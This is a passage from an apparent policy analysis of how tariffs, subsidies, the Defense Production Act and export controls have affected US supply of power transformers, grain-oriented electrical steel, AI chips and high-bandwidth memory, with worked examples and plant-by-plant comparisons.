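In CSIS's most alarming scenario, a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout. That increase equals the entire cost of the chips, but CSIS also says that the United States imports only about 60% of the chips it uses. A tariff on 60% of the buildout's chips would add about $860 billion.

CSIS finds that a tariff would add minimal cost if it exempted companies that invest in American manufacturing. Lutnick has promised exemptions of this kind, so CCIA and ITIF are estimating the cost of a harsher tariff than the one he describes. The actual cost would depend largely on how generous the exemptions were and whether they covered companies that assemble servers as well as those that make chips.

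CSIS recommends exempting chips for American data centers for five years, then phasing in tariffs as domestic plants reach set levels of output. This would avoid taxing buyers before they have an American alternative. However, importers would benefit if the domestic plants fell behind schedule, and a company that both imports chips and builds plants could profit from its own delays.

### The tariffs now proposed on allies

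The United States already taxes many other goods from its allies. In July it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies that it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labor (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*). In November the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed further tariffs on 14 trading partners under Section 301 because of excess industrial capacity. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap for Korea* (2026) reports that the proposal would cap the rate at 15% for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and Switzerland, and that the tariffs would not take effect before a hearing on January 25.

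Greer's justification is also an objection to open trade. He argues that other governments built up their industries with financial support and low wages, at the expense of American manufacturing. If he is right, high prices and demand alone may not bring factories to the United States, because they did not determine where existing factories were built. CCIA replies that data center equipment is in short supply, so a tariff meant to reduce a surplus makes no sense for it. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argues that even where excess capacity exists, the tariffs will set back American efforts against it.

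Greer's proposal for Taiwan accepts much of CCIA's argument. It excludes servers, processors, memory and circuit boards from the new duty, according to 羅 (2026), *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. But it exempts power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would avoid the duty, while a company that imported the power supplies and fans separately to assemble racks in Texas would pay it. The administration wants companies to assemble servers in the United States, but this would encourage them to do it abroad.

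### War and blockade

Buying from allies is cheap only as long as they can deliver. Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to CCIA. China could stop that production with a blockade, without attacking any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The Taipei Times reports that Taiwan's government is planning its first joint exercise to practice escorting fuel tankers through a Chinese blockade.

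Campanella and Haigh support subsidies for American plants because of this danger. They cite an industry forecast that the United States will have almost 30% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2032. Even then, losing Taiwan's output would be a disaster for AI developers.

The risk also differs greatly between allies. A blockade of Taiwan would not stop ASML from shipping machines from the Netherlands or trucks from bringing transformers across the Mexican border. The risk of a blockade is a good reason to depend less on Taiwan, including by buying more from other allies, but not to tax imports from all of them.

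Private companies will not prepare for a blockade as thoroughly as the country might want. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a blockade that would cost the American economy $1 trillion, and that extra domestic plants would reduce that loss by a quarter. On average, the plants would save the country $5 billion a year. A cloud company that bore 5% of the loss would save only $250 million a year, so it would not pay a premium much larger than that for chips made at home.

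Demand alone therefore won't produce enough protection, so the government has a reason to pay for some of it. The targeting principle implies that it should fund the plants or a reserve directly. A reserve would suit transformers, which last for decades, much better than AI chips, which become outdated within a few years.

### Suppliers that gain from scarcity

High prices do not always lead companies to expand, because extra output can lower the price of everything they sell. Suppose a component's only supplier sells 90 units at $10 each, and each unit costs $2 to make. It earns $720. If it made 105 units and the price fell to $8, it would earn only $630, even before paying for a new factory.

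Competition changes this. If three companies make 30 units each, each earns $240. A company that alone adds 15 units raises its profit to $270, while its rivals' profits fall to $180 each. Each company therefore has a reason to expand, but the three earn more in total if none does, which gives them a reason to collude. Memory makers have done so before. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to fix DRAM prices.

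A tariff doesn't solve this problem unless it brings in a new competitor, and it can even give domestic companies more power over prices by shutting out foreign rivals. The government could instead subsidize a new supplier or promise to buy a set quantity, which would make expansion profitable even if prices fell. This would be easier for transformers, which many companies already know how to make, than for EUV machines, which only ASML can build.

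## What moved transformer production

The United States has used tariffs, tax credits and the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get more transformers built at home. The tariff on electrical steel came first. It led American companies to import the steel as finished transformer cores, which the tariff's supporters did not want.

### Steel and cores

President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on electrical steel from most countries in 2018. It covered the grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) used to make transformer cores, but not finished cores. Imports of finished cores rose from $29 million in 2016 to $205 million in 2019, in 2024 dollars, according to Commerce Department figures in the Congressional Research Service report. Canada and Mexico supplied about 95% of the 2019 total. Cleveland-Cliffs, the only American maker of GOES, says core makers in those two countries used steel from outside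 North America, which avoided the tariff by entering the United States as finished cores.

Economists measure this kind of problem with the effective rate of protection. It compares what tariffs do to the price a manufacturer can charge with what they do to the cost of its materials:

effective rate of protection = (output tariff − input share × input tariff) ÷ (1 − input share)

The input share is the taxed material's share of the product's price under free trade. Suppose a transformer sells for $100 and contains $25 of steel, leaving $75 for labor, machinery, other materials and profit. A 25% steel tariff raises the cost of the steel to $31.25. If buyers can still import a transformer for $100, the American manufacturer cannot raise its price, so it has only $68.75 left. That is 8.3% less than before, so the effective rate of protection is −8.3% and the tariff works like a tax on making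 transformers in the United States.

Core makers suffer much more, because a core is mostly steel. In the earlier example of a $1,000 core with $600 of steel in it, a 25% steel tariff gives an effective rate of −37.5%. This helps explain why imports of cores grew so fast. An American company could avoid most of the penalty by importing the core and doing the rest of the work at home. The Department of Energy suggested in 2024 that the tariff had made it uncompetitive to import the steel and make the core in the United States.

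The tariff probably does not explain the whole increase. The import figures start two years before it took effect. The calculation also assumes that the American price of GOES rose by the full 25%, but South Korea, which supplied 85% of US GOES imports as of 2020, could ship steel duty-free up to a quota of roughly three-quarters of its 2017 volume. Still, an industry analysis concluded that companies were importing cores to avoid the duty on steel, and Commerce found that the imports had displaced American production.

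Monthly imports of transformer cores passed $40 million in 2025, up from $10 million in 2018, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. Some of that growth reflects higher prices and greater demand for transformers, so the tariff does not explain all of it.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Trump ended the steel tariff exemptions for Canada, Mexico and South Korea, and in June he doubled the tariff to 50%. If steel makes up 25% of a transformer's value and competing imports face no tariff, the doubling lowered the transformer maker's effective rate of protection from −8.3% to −16.7%.

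Commerce had already found in an investigation that imports of cores and laminations, the thin steel sheets inside a core, threatened national security. The government extended the 50% tariff to both in August 2025. At first importers paid only on the value of the metal in each product. Taxing the steel in an imported core at the same rate as other steel brings the effective rate of protection for American core makers back to zero, whatever share of a core's value is steel. This removes the reason to import cores but gives American core makers no advantage.

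Since April 2026, importers have paid the tariff on the full value of the product, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* (2026). The rate for listed grid equipment is 15% until the end of 2027. With a 15% tariff on imported transformers, the American manufacturer in the example can charge $115. It pays $37.50 for steel and has $77.50 left, so the effective rate is +3.3%.

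The April change raised the duty on some products, even though it looks like a large cut. If a transformer is one-quarter metal by value, a 50% tariff on the metal comes to 12.5% of the full price, which is less than 15%. For a core that is 60% steel, the old method came to 30% of the price, so a 15% rate would halve the duty.

The current tariffs can help or hurt an American transformer maker, depending on how much taxed metal it uses. With a 50% tariff on metal and a 15% tariff on transformers, the manufacturer breaks even when metal makes up 30% of the transformer's price. Steel alone may make up less than that. But the United States has also taxed certain copper products at 50% since August 2025, and transformer makers may need those for their windings. If steel and copper together make up 35% of the price, the effective rate of protection is −3.8%. Core makers need a tariff of more than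 30% on imported cores to offset the tariff on steel, so a rate of 15% or 25% would leave them worse off than free trade.

These calculations include only the metals tariffs. Trump's general tariffs of 2025 gave American manufacturers some extra protection. However, EEPower reports that Canadian and Mexican goods could avoid those tariffs under USMCA, the North American trade agreement.

On January 1, 2028, the rate on grid equipment is due to rise to 25%, which would give the transformer maker in the example an effective rate of +16.7%. A company deciding today whether to build a factory should care more about the 2028 rate than the current one, because the factory probably wouldn't open before then. But the metals tariffs have changed so often that few companies would base that decision on a rate more than a year away. Foreign manufacturers can also reduce the duty to 10% by using American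 metal, which helps Cleveland-Cliffs more than it helps American transformer factories.

#### Why there is still one American supplier

Eight years of tariffs have not brought a second American producer of grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) into the market. The Department of Energy said in 2022 that Big River Steel in Arkansas, which U.S. Steel owns, could upgrade its plant to make GOES. U.S. Steel launched an electrical steel line in Arkansas in 2023 with a capacity of 200,000 tons a year, but intended most of the output for electric vehicles and motors.

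Efficiency rules may also have discouraged investment, because a new rule could take away many of a steelmaker's customers even if a tariff raised prices. In January 2023 the department proposed a standard for distribution transformers that might have forced manufacturers to switch from GOES to amorphous steel, which wastes less energy in the core. Forty-seven senators objected that the rule could worsen the shortage. The final standard, issued in April 2024, was weaker and let manufacturers keep using GOES. By August 2026 the department was reconsidering that standard, according to *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* (McCormick, 2026).

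### Where the Defense Production Act money went

None of the $500 million that followed President Biden's 2022 determination is known to have reached transformers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy put half of it into electric heat pumps, and the Pentagon said it would spend the other half on critical minerals for large batteries and on other purposes.

Trump's determination of April 2026 was broader. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists transformers, electrical core steel and the tools to make them, so the department could fund a steel mill or a core factory as well as a transformer plant. But the determination added no money, and in June the Department of Energy (2026) promised coal projects up to half of the $1 billion Congress had provided in 2025.

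In October, the grid received DPA money for power lines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) reports up to $150 million in funding toward a 223-mile line between Beluga and Healy that will cost about $418 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) reports up to $50 million to replace wires on existing lines with better ones and install sensors that show how much current a line can safely carry as the weather changes. This work should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would.

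Neither project pays for a transformer factory. The Virginia project could still help a data center get power sooner, because it moves more electricity over existing lines. A new line like the one in Alaska usually needs its own transformers, so it adds to demand. Together with the coal awards and the $42 million for a gas pipeline, these two projects account for up to $742 million of the $1 billion.

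Other federal grid money in October came from a grid grant program rather than the DPA. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is to receive $250 million from that program for 84 projects that should add 2.5 gigawatts of grid capacity, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026). Boudreau (2026) reported in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to the DPA as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out. The DPA seems to be partly replacing an ordinary budget for grid upgrades, which would explain why so little of the DPA money is for manufacturing.

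One possible exception is a steel mill in Butler. In early October, WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026) reported that the mill was getting money to expand production of a material critical to the grid. If that was DPA money, it is the first known to have gone into the transformer supply chain. It would also be well targeted, because transformer factories cannot expand far without more core steel.

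The department's plan for a program of up to $375 million addresses the problem more directly than the October grants do. Jereza (2026), who runs the department's Office of Electricity, describes it in *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* as a way to refurbish old equipment, standardize designs, use more American materials and develop solid-state transformers, which convert power with electronics. Jereza expects the program to reduce imports and lead times for critical components by up to 10%. A 10% cut would help by taking about 13 weeks off a 128-week wait, but a buyer would still wait more than two years. The $230 million that the department offered in late October may be the first part of this program, and no company has yet had time to build anything with it.

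### Tax credits and three plants

Tax credits have done more than the DPA for transformer factories, but the amounts are small. The Congressional Research Service lists four projects whose owners have disclosed credits under the 48C program. Eaton received $13.3 million and another $1.3 million for its factory in Waukesha, Wisconsin. Prolec GE received $8 million to expand production in Shreveport, Louisiana, and Siemens Energy received $18.3 million for its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. These credits total about $41 million, or 0.4% of the $10 billion the program awarded. Other companies may have received credits without disclosing them.

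The Siemens plant is one of three whose histories help to separate the effects of demand, tariffs and subsidies.

| Plant | Announced | Product | Planned investment | Known public money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | February 2024 | Large power transformers | $150 million | $18.3 million federal tax credit | Production due in early 2027 |
| Cleveland-Cliffs, Weirton, West Virginia | July 2024 | Distribution transformers | $150 million | $50 million forgivable state loan | Dropped in May 2025 |
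| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | September 2025 | Large power transformers | $457 million | No disclosed 48C credit | Opening planned for 2028 |

Siemens Energy announced its Charlotte plant a year before the 2025 tariffs and gave growing demand for grid equipment as the reason. The tax credit covers about 12% of the cost. The government announced the first awards in March 2024, after Siemens had made its plan public, but the company may have applied earlier and counted on winning. The credit could have led Siemens to build a larger plant or to choose Charlotte over a foreign site, but Siemens would very likely have responded to the American shortage without it.

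Cleveland-Cliffs had several reasons to build in Weirton. It had an empty warehouse there and 600 laid-off workers from its tinplate mill, and the state offered to pay a third of the cost. In its 2024 announcement, the company cited the shortage of distribution transformers and said the final efficiency standard made the plant viable by supporting long-term use of GOES. The plant would also have used the company's own steel.

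In May 2025, Cleveland-Cliffs dropped its plan to build a transformer plant in West Virginia, according to *Cleveland-Cliffs Pulls Plug on Plan to Build West Virginia Transformer Plant* (De Lombaerde, 2025). Its chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, said the partner that was to supply the transformer technology was having second thoughts about the plant's location and size and would build its next one alone. Cleveland-Cliffs was also trying to save $300 million a year and was about to lay off nearly 1,000 workers.

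The steel tariff may have made it easier for Cleveland-Cliffs to give up the plant. Goncalves expected to sell steel to the former partner at market prices, because the partner could no longer import it from Japan, South Korea or China. A steelmaker that can sell all its GOES at a price raised by the tariff has little to gain from making transformers itself. Weirton is only one case, and the country may lose no output if the partner builds a plant of the same size elsewhere.

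Hitachi Energy's Virginia plant is the best candidate for a tariff effect. The company announced the plant, part of a plan to invest more than $1 billion in the United States, a month after the government extended the metals tariffs to transformer cores. It said the plant would help meet demand from AI and strengthen the domestic supply chain. A new 48C award cannot explain the decision, because the program's money had run out in January 2025. State aid might have influenced the choice of Virginia. The company is also nearly tripling its output of large transformers in Quebec, which suggests that it would have expanded somewhere without an American tariff, though the tariff may have moved part of that expansion to Virginia.

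### Large and distribution transformers

Waits for the two kinds of transformer have moved in different directions, which helps show what worked. According to the Congressional Research Service, the wait for a distribution transformer was about two years in 2024, four times as long as before 2022. By mid-2025 it had fallen to 30 weeks.

Large power transformers did not follow this pattern. Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, put the average wait for transformers at 24 to 36 weeks before the pandemic and 115 to 130 weeks in 2025. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, gave a range of 120 to 210 weeks in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025 is near the bottom of that range, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the sources measured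 different things.

The 2025 tariffs cannot explain the shorter wait for distribution transformers. Trump raised the steel tariff to 50% only in June 2025, and the government did not extend it to transformer cores until August. The government had not funded any factories under the Defense Production Act. Tax credits might have helped if Eaton and Prolec GE opened new lines in time.

Imports are a more likely cause of the shorter wait. If the estimates for 2023 and 2025 are comparable, imports rose from under a third of supply to about half, so foreign factories did much to shorten it. Buyers may also have cancelled duplicate orders, which would shorten the wait even if factories made no more transformers.

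Manufacturers can expand output of distribution transformers more easily than output of large power transformers, because the designs are simpler and they make many more of them. The Department of Energy estimated that companies shipped 1.5 million distribution transformers in 2021. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimated a 2025 shortage of 10% for distribution transformers and 30% for large power transformers. A policy that treats all transformers alike can therefore put money where the shortage is already easing. The proposed extension of the 45X production credit has this problem because it covers only distribution transformers, while large data centers need large power transformers.

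The two kinds differ less in how much their prices rose. After inflation, both cost roughly 40% more in 2024 than in 2020. Jereza writes that some transformers now cost four to nine times as much as they did five years ago, but those must be extreme cases.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

The most detailed forecast of the shortage is in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), which the two Johns Hopkins researchers published in *Cell Reports Sustainability* in November. It covers transformers, converters, inverters and the backup power systems in data centers.

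Yao and Dvorkin first estimate how much equipment the country will need each year, both for growth and to replace equipment that fails. They assume that the share of transformers that have failed by age *t* is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

where α sets how long the equipment lasts and β sets how closely the failures bunch together. In the optimistic case α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so about 31% of transformers fail by age 40 and half fail by age 46. In the pessimistic case, half fail by age 39.

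The model then calculates the materials needed to build the equipment. Ordinary transformers require 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA) of electrical capacity, while data-center transformers require 446 tons of steel and 280 tons of copper. The model uses trade and production statistics to estimate how much of each material will be available to American manufacturers, then divides that supply among the types of equipment. Equipment that can't be built with the available materials counts as a shortage.

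Ordinary transformers run short only in 2030, and only if electricity demand grows fast. In that case, the country needs about 739 GVA and gets 632, a shortage of 14.5%. Copper runs short first, in 2027. Data-center transformers, which the model counts separately, run short even with moderate growth, and about half of the demand for them goes unmet in 2027.

Yao and Dvorkin warn that the shortage of ordinary transformers appears so late in their model partly because of how it allocates materials. The model gives transformers for the grid priority over equipment for power plants, and puts data centers and electric-vehicle chargers last. Dvorkin expects the market to do nearly the opposite. He told Fortune that transformers will go first to whoever pays the highest premium, as Tuddenham reported. Utilities will have to outbid data-center developers and will pass the cost on to their customers,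 he said in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). If he is right, AI developers will get more transformers than the model predicts and households will bear more of the shortage.

The model also leaves out prices. If copper became scarce, transformer makers could outbid companies that need it less, and some would switch to aluminum windings. The estimate of available copper depends on the industry's past material use, and changing that assumption within its historical range moves the total equipment shortage in 2030 from 21% to 37%. Yao and Dvorkin describe their numbers as scenarios, which is more accurate than calling them forecasts.

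The model treats steel as one material, which is a more serious problem for tariff policy. The United States makes plenty of ordinary steel but has only one source of GOES, so the model could show enough steel in a year when core makers cannot get what they need. The model also leaves out factory capacity, although manufacturers in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) name labor and raw materials as their main obstacles to expansion. Both omissions could make the real shortage worse than the forecast.

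Two further scenarios are useful for comparing policies. In one, trade disruption cuts supplies of materials from less predictable partners by 70%, and the 2030 transformer shortage grows from 14.5% to 25%. The cut does not apply to NATO members, major allies or the rest of North America, so the scenario is of little use for judging tariffs on Canada or South Korea. In the other, utilities use sensors to get more out of their existing transformers and need 10% fewer new ones, and the shortage falls to 5%. This measure is cheap and needs no new factory, but Yao and Dvorkin assume the 10% saving and do not test whether utilities can achieve it.

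News coverage of the study is somewhat confusing about lead times. Trapnell and Tuddenham both report that waits have quadrupled in four years, to more than two years. That closely matches the February 2024 estimate for distribution transformers, whose wait has since fallen to about 30 weeks. The figure is still roughly right for large power transformers, but it should not count as new evidence about either kind.

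### Demand, tariffs or subsidies

Demand explains most of the expansion. Manufacturers of grid equipment around the world invested $7 billion in new factories in 2023 and 2024, before the tariffs of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*. They announced at least 50 new plants and expansions, and about half of the investment was meant to serve the American market. The $41 million in disclosed 48C credits is little more than 1% of that half, which is about $3.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the $7 billion includes other equipment and some plants outside the United States.

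Subsidies also raised demand for transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* lists data centers and a near doubling of spending on factory construction as causes of the shortage, and attributes the construction spending to the tax incentives of the Inflation Reduction Act. The same law that gave Siemens a credit for making transformers also helped other companies build factories that needed them. Nobody has estimated which effect was larger.

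The 2018 steel tariff probably reduced core production in the United States, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any other tariff effect. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 weakened the incentive to import cores and may have helped bring Hitachi's plant to Virginia, but it is too early for them to have added much to transformer output. DPA funding has had no visible effect on output because almost none of the money went to transformer production.

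The most useful data for firming up these judgments would be quarterly shipments from each factory, measured in units of capacity, with large and distribution transformers counted separately. Analysts could then compare growth in the United States with growth in countries that face the same demand but have no such tariff. If American capacity grew by 60% between 2025 and 2029 while capacity in Canada and Europe grew by 45%, American policy might explain up to 15 percentage points of American growth. Some of that could be production that moved across the border, so analysts would also need to check whether total output had risen.

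They would also need GOES prices in the United States and South Korea, to see how much of the steel tariff American transformer makers pay. They would need the actual share of steel and copper in those manufacturers' costs too. Order books would show how many buyers had reserved the same capacity twice. The 48C applications might show what companies planned to build without a credit, although applicants had a reason to make the credit sound essential. Companies keep most of this information private, but the government could use the DPA to demand much of it.

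## What moved high-bandwidth memory production

US policy has so far done more to keep high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from China than to add to the world's supply. The US-subsidized plants in Idaho, New York and Indiana have not yet made any HBM. Most of the expansion that AI developers rely on today is in South Korea and Taiwan, and the memory makers attribute it to demand.

### How makers build HBM

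HBM starts as DRAM chips, called dies, on a silicon wafer. The factory etches thousands of deep holes through each die and fills them with copper, which will carry signals and power between the layers. It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 50 microns (roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper) and cuts it into dies. Machines stack eight, twelve or more dies on a base die that manages data traffic, and join the layers with tiny solder bumps. A packaging company, most often TSMC, then mounts several finished stacks beside a processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring.

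Stacking wastes a lot of memory because one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of working once it is in place, about 69% of the stacks work (0.97^12 ≈ 0.69). At 90% per layer, only about 28% work. A maker that is slightly worse at each step therefore has far less to sell. Failures are most expensive in the last step, when the stacks are attached to the processor, because they can ruin the processor and every stack attached to it.

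Output depends on the number of wafers, the share of stacks that work and the capacity for final packaging. A company that is short of wafers can't raise output by adding stacking machines, and if three-quarters of its stacks fail, more wafers will add little.

HBM also uses wafers that could have made ordinary memory, and it uses them less efficiently. Its dies are larger for the same amount of memory, and more of them go to waste. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation, took about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard server memory, to produce the same number of bits. At that ratio, a company that makes 100,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month and moves 12,000 of them to HBM would lose 12% of its original output of bits and gain back only 4% as HBM, so its total output would fall by 8%.

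This is one reason the AI boom has made memory scarce for everyone. Borecraft's May 2026 blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* cites TrendForce data showing that DRAM contract prices rose 58% to 63% in a single quarter. The research firm SemiAnalysis described the shortage as once-in-four-decades. High prices for ordinary memory then lead manufacturers to move wafers back from HBM, as SK Hynix did in 2026 when it shifted some of its HBM4 capacity to DRAM. A policy that adds wafers helps both products, while one that adds only stacking capacity may not increase the output of either.

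### American plants and their foreign counterparts

The two companies with large American memory projects are also expanding in Asia, so we can compare what the same managers did with and without US money.

| Plant | Work | Announced | US grant | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | DRAM wafers | September 2022 | Up to $6.2 billion, shared with New York | First wafer due in mid-2027 |
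| Micron, Clay, New York | DRAM wafers | October 2022 | Shared with Idaho | Under construction |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | April 2024 | Up to $458 million | Production due in second half of 2029 |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | DRAM wafers for HBM | April 2024 | None | Cleanroom opened in October 2025 |
| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju, South Korea | Memory packaging | January 2026 | None | Completion planned for end of 2027 |
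| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM wafers | January 2026 | None | Output planned from second half of 2027 |

#### Indiana

SK Hynix announced its $3.87 billion Indiana plant in April 2024 and expected to start mass production in the second half of 2028. The Commerce Department finalized the CHIPS award that December, but the company didn't break ground until August 27, 2026. The schedule has slipped by a year during the worst memory shortage in decades. Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026) reports that the cleanroom is due to open in October 2028 and mass production to start in the second half of 2029.

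SK Hynix moved much faster in South Korea. In the same month it announced the Indiana plant, it revived M15X, a factory in Cheongju it had shelved in 2023 when memory prices collapsed, and it opened the cleanroom there 18 months later. However, it already owned the M15X site and had begun work on the building. The newer P&T7 plant is a better comparison because it does the same kind of work as the Indiana plant. SK Hynix announced P&T7 21 months after the Indiana plant, plans to spend about three times as much on it, and expects to complete it about ten months before the Indiana cleanroom opens.

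SK Hynix didn't need American money to expand, as its Korean plants show. But those plants aren't a test of expansion without subsidies, because South Korea gives large chipmakers a tax credit for their investments, which it raised from 15% to 20% in 2025.

The $458 million Indiana grant equals less than six days of SK Hynix's HBM revenue, which Bernstein estimates at $7.6 billion for the third quarter. The federal investment tax credit is worth more. If the whole $4 billion cost of the plant qualified at 35%, the credit would come to $1.4 billion, and together with the grant it would cover 46% of the cost. That could easily have decided where SK Hynix built the plant. The credit's year-end deadline may also explain why SK Hynix broke ground when it did.

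Still, SK Hynix's Indiana plant will add little to the supply of memory by itself. *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant* (Chen 2026) reports that it will package HBM but not make the dies, which will have to come from elsewhere, presumably South Korea. If wafers are the scarce input in 2029, each stack assembled in Indiana will replace one that SK Hynix would have assembled in Cheongju. The plant also offers limited protection in a war, because it would still need Korean dies.

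#### Idaho and New York

Micron's projects are better evidence that subsidies can move production. In 2021 the company estimated that making memory in the United States cost 35% to 45% more than in cheaper countries with established chip industries, and it asked for government help to close the gap. It announced the Idaho plant three weeks after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and the New York plant a month after that. Memory prices were falling at the time, and Micron was cutting its investment budget for the next year by about 30%, so the new subsidy can explain the announcements but strong demand can't.

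Demand seems to have had more influence on when Micron built its new plants. It planned to start construction in New York in 2024 but didn't hold the ceremonial groundbreaking until January 2026, after memory prices had soared. Slow environmental reviews also contributed to the delay. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, reported in July that work in New York had begun ahead of schedule, but that must mean a later schedule than the one from 2022. In Idaho, where Micron already had its headquarters and main research center, the first new plant is due to produce its first wafer in mid-2027, almost five years after the announcement, according to the Chinese financial site East Money. Customers will still have to approve HBM made from its dies.

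In January 2026, Micron chose a quicker way to expand in Taiwan, agreeing to pay $1.8 billion for an existing chip factory in Tongluo. It expected significant DRAM output from the second half of 2027. Buying a finished building avoids construction, the slowest part of an expansion. American subsidies mostly support new construction, so they do little to speed up supply in this way.

A subsidy can also fail to get a plant built. Stan (2026), in *SK Hynix breaks ground on a $4B memory packaging hub in Indiana*, contrasts the Indiana project with a packaging plant that Intel planned in Wrocław, Poland. Intel cancelled the Polish plant after the European Commission had approved state aid for it. Intel was short of cash and customers in those years, while SK Hynix had more orders than it could fill.

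Micron says it is spending more because of demand. In July 2026 it raised its planned American spending from about $200 billion to more than $250 billion through 2035, citing AI's need for memory. In August it added a $10 billion research laboratory in Boise, and its chief executive said that AI had changed the value of memory (Dina, 2026, *Micron is spending $10bn on a memory research lab*). Investors were less sure, and Micron's shares had fallen 29% in July.

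Companies have reasons to credit demand when speaking to investors and subsidies when speaking to politicians, so these explanations are weak evidence. Micron's goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States is more telling. Micron set that goal in October 2022 and repeated it in July 2026, after greatly increasing its planned spending. That is roughly what one would expect if the CHIPS Act had influenced where Micron builds and AI had then led it to build more.

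### Tariff threats to memory makers

Lutnick made the most direct threat on January 16, 2026, at Micron's ceremony in New York. He said companies wanting to make memory could either build in America or pay a 100% tariff. The chip tariff President Trump had signed two days earlier didn't cover HBM sold on its own. Lutnick repeated the choice in September without giving a rate, and Yonhap reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were watching closely. One idea then under discussion was a separate rate and quota for each country, with guidance for its main chipmakers. In December, Trump threatened a tariff of up to 300%.

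The Korean makers' known plans changed little after these threats. SK Hynix broke ground in Indiana on the plant it had promised in 2024, at almost the same cost and with a later opening date. Its subsidiary Solidigm dropped the $45 billion plan for memory plants in New York over export licences. Samsung's large new plant in Texas is for processors. Micron did expand its plans, but it was already the most committed to building in the United States.

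A tariff effect is more plausible for Micron's earlier increase. In June 2025, while the Commerce Department was investigating chip imports, the company added $30 billion to its planned US investment, including a second Idaho factory and a facility to package HBM. But AI demand had also grown quickly, and Micron was negotiating over its CHIPS funding with the same department. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

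A tariff on HBM imported on its own would tax very little, because SK Hynix and Samsung send most of their stacks to Taiwan, where TSMC packages them with processors. A tariff on servers would tax the memory inside them, but the server importers would pay it. In a shortage, those importers can't threaten to buy their memory elsewhere, so SK Hynix would feel little pressure to move production.

The shortage of American chip workers may also be worse than CSIS expects. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-owned *Global Times*, cites a forecast that the industry will be short 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030, about twice CSIS's figure. A shortage that large would delay a Korean memory plant in the United States whether a tariff or a subsidy had brought it there.

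### The controls of December 2024

The United States restricted China's supply of HBM on December 2, 2024. Under the new rule, a stack needs a licence to be shipped to China if its memory bandwidth density, the data it can move per second divided by the area it covers, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. HBM2E, which reached the market in 2020, moves about 460 gigabytes per second from a stack of about 110 square millimeters, a density of about 4.2, so the rule covers even fairly old HBM. It also covers foreign-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule. Without that provision it would have had little effect, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea.

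The rule appears to cover HBM2E, judging by the arithmetic and by how buyers behaved, although the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering only more advanced memory. Most of the Samsung memory that Chinese companies hoarded before the deadline was HBM2E, and they would have had little reason to hurry if they could have kept buying it.

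Companies did not have to comply until December 31, and the press had been reporting the government's plans for months, so China had time to hoard memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that it acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the deadline. It had memory to spare because it had won little business from American chip designers at the time.

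Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in that month were enough for 875,000 chips, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. If the government had applied the rule the day it announced it, China would have felt the shortage about a year earlier. The 7 million figure comes from a single research firm, but even half as many stacks would have covered more than six months of Huawei's production.

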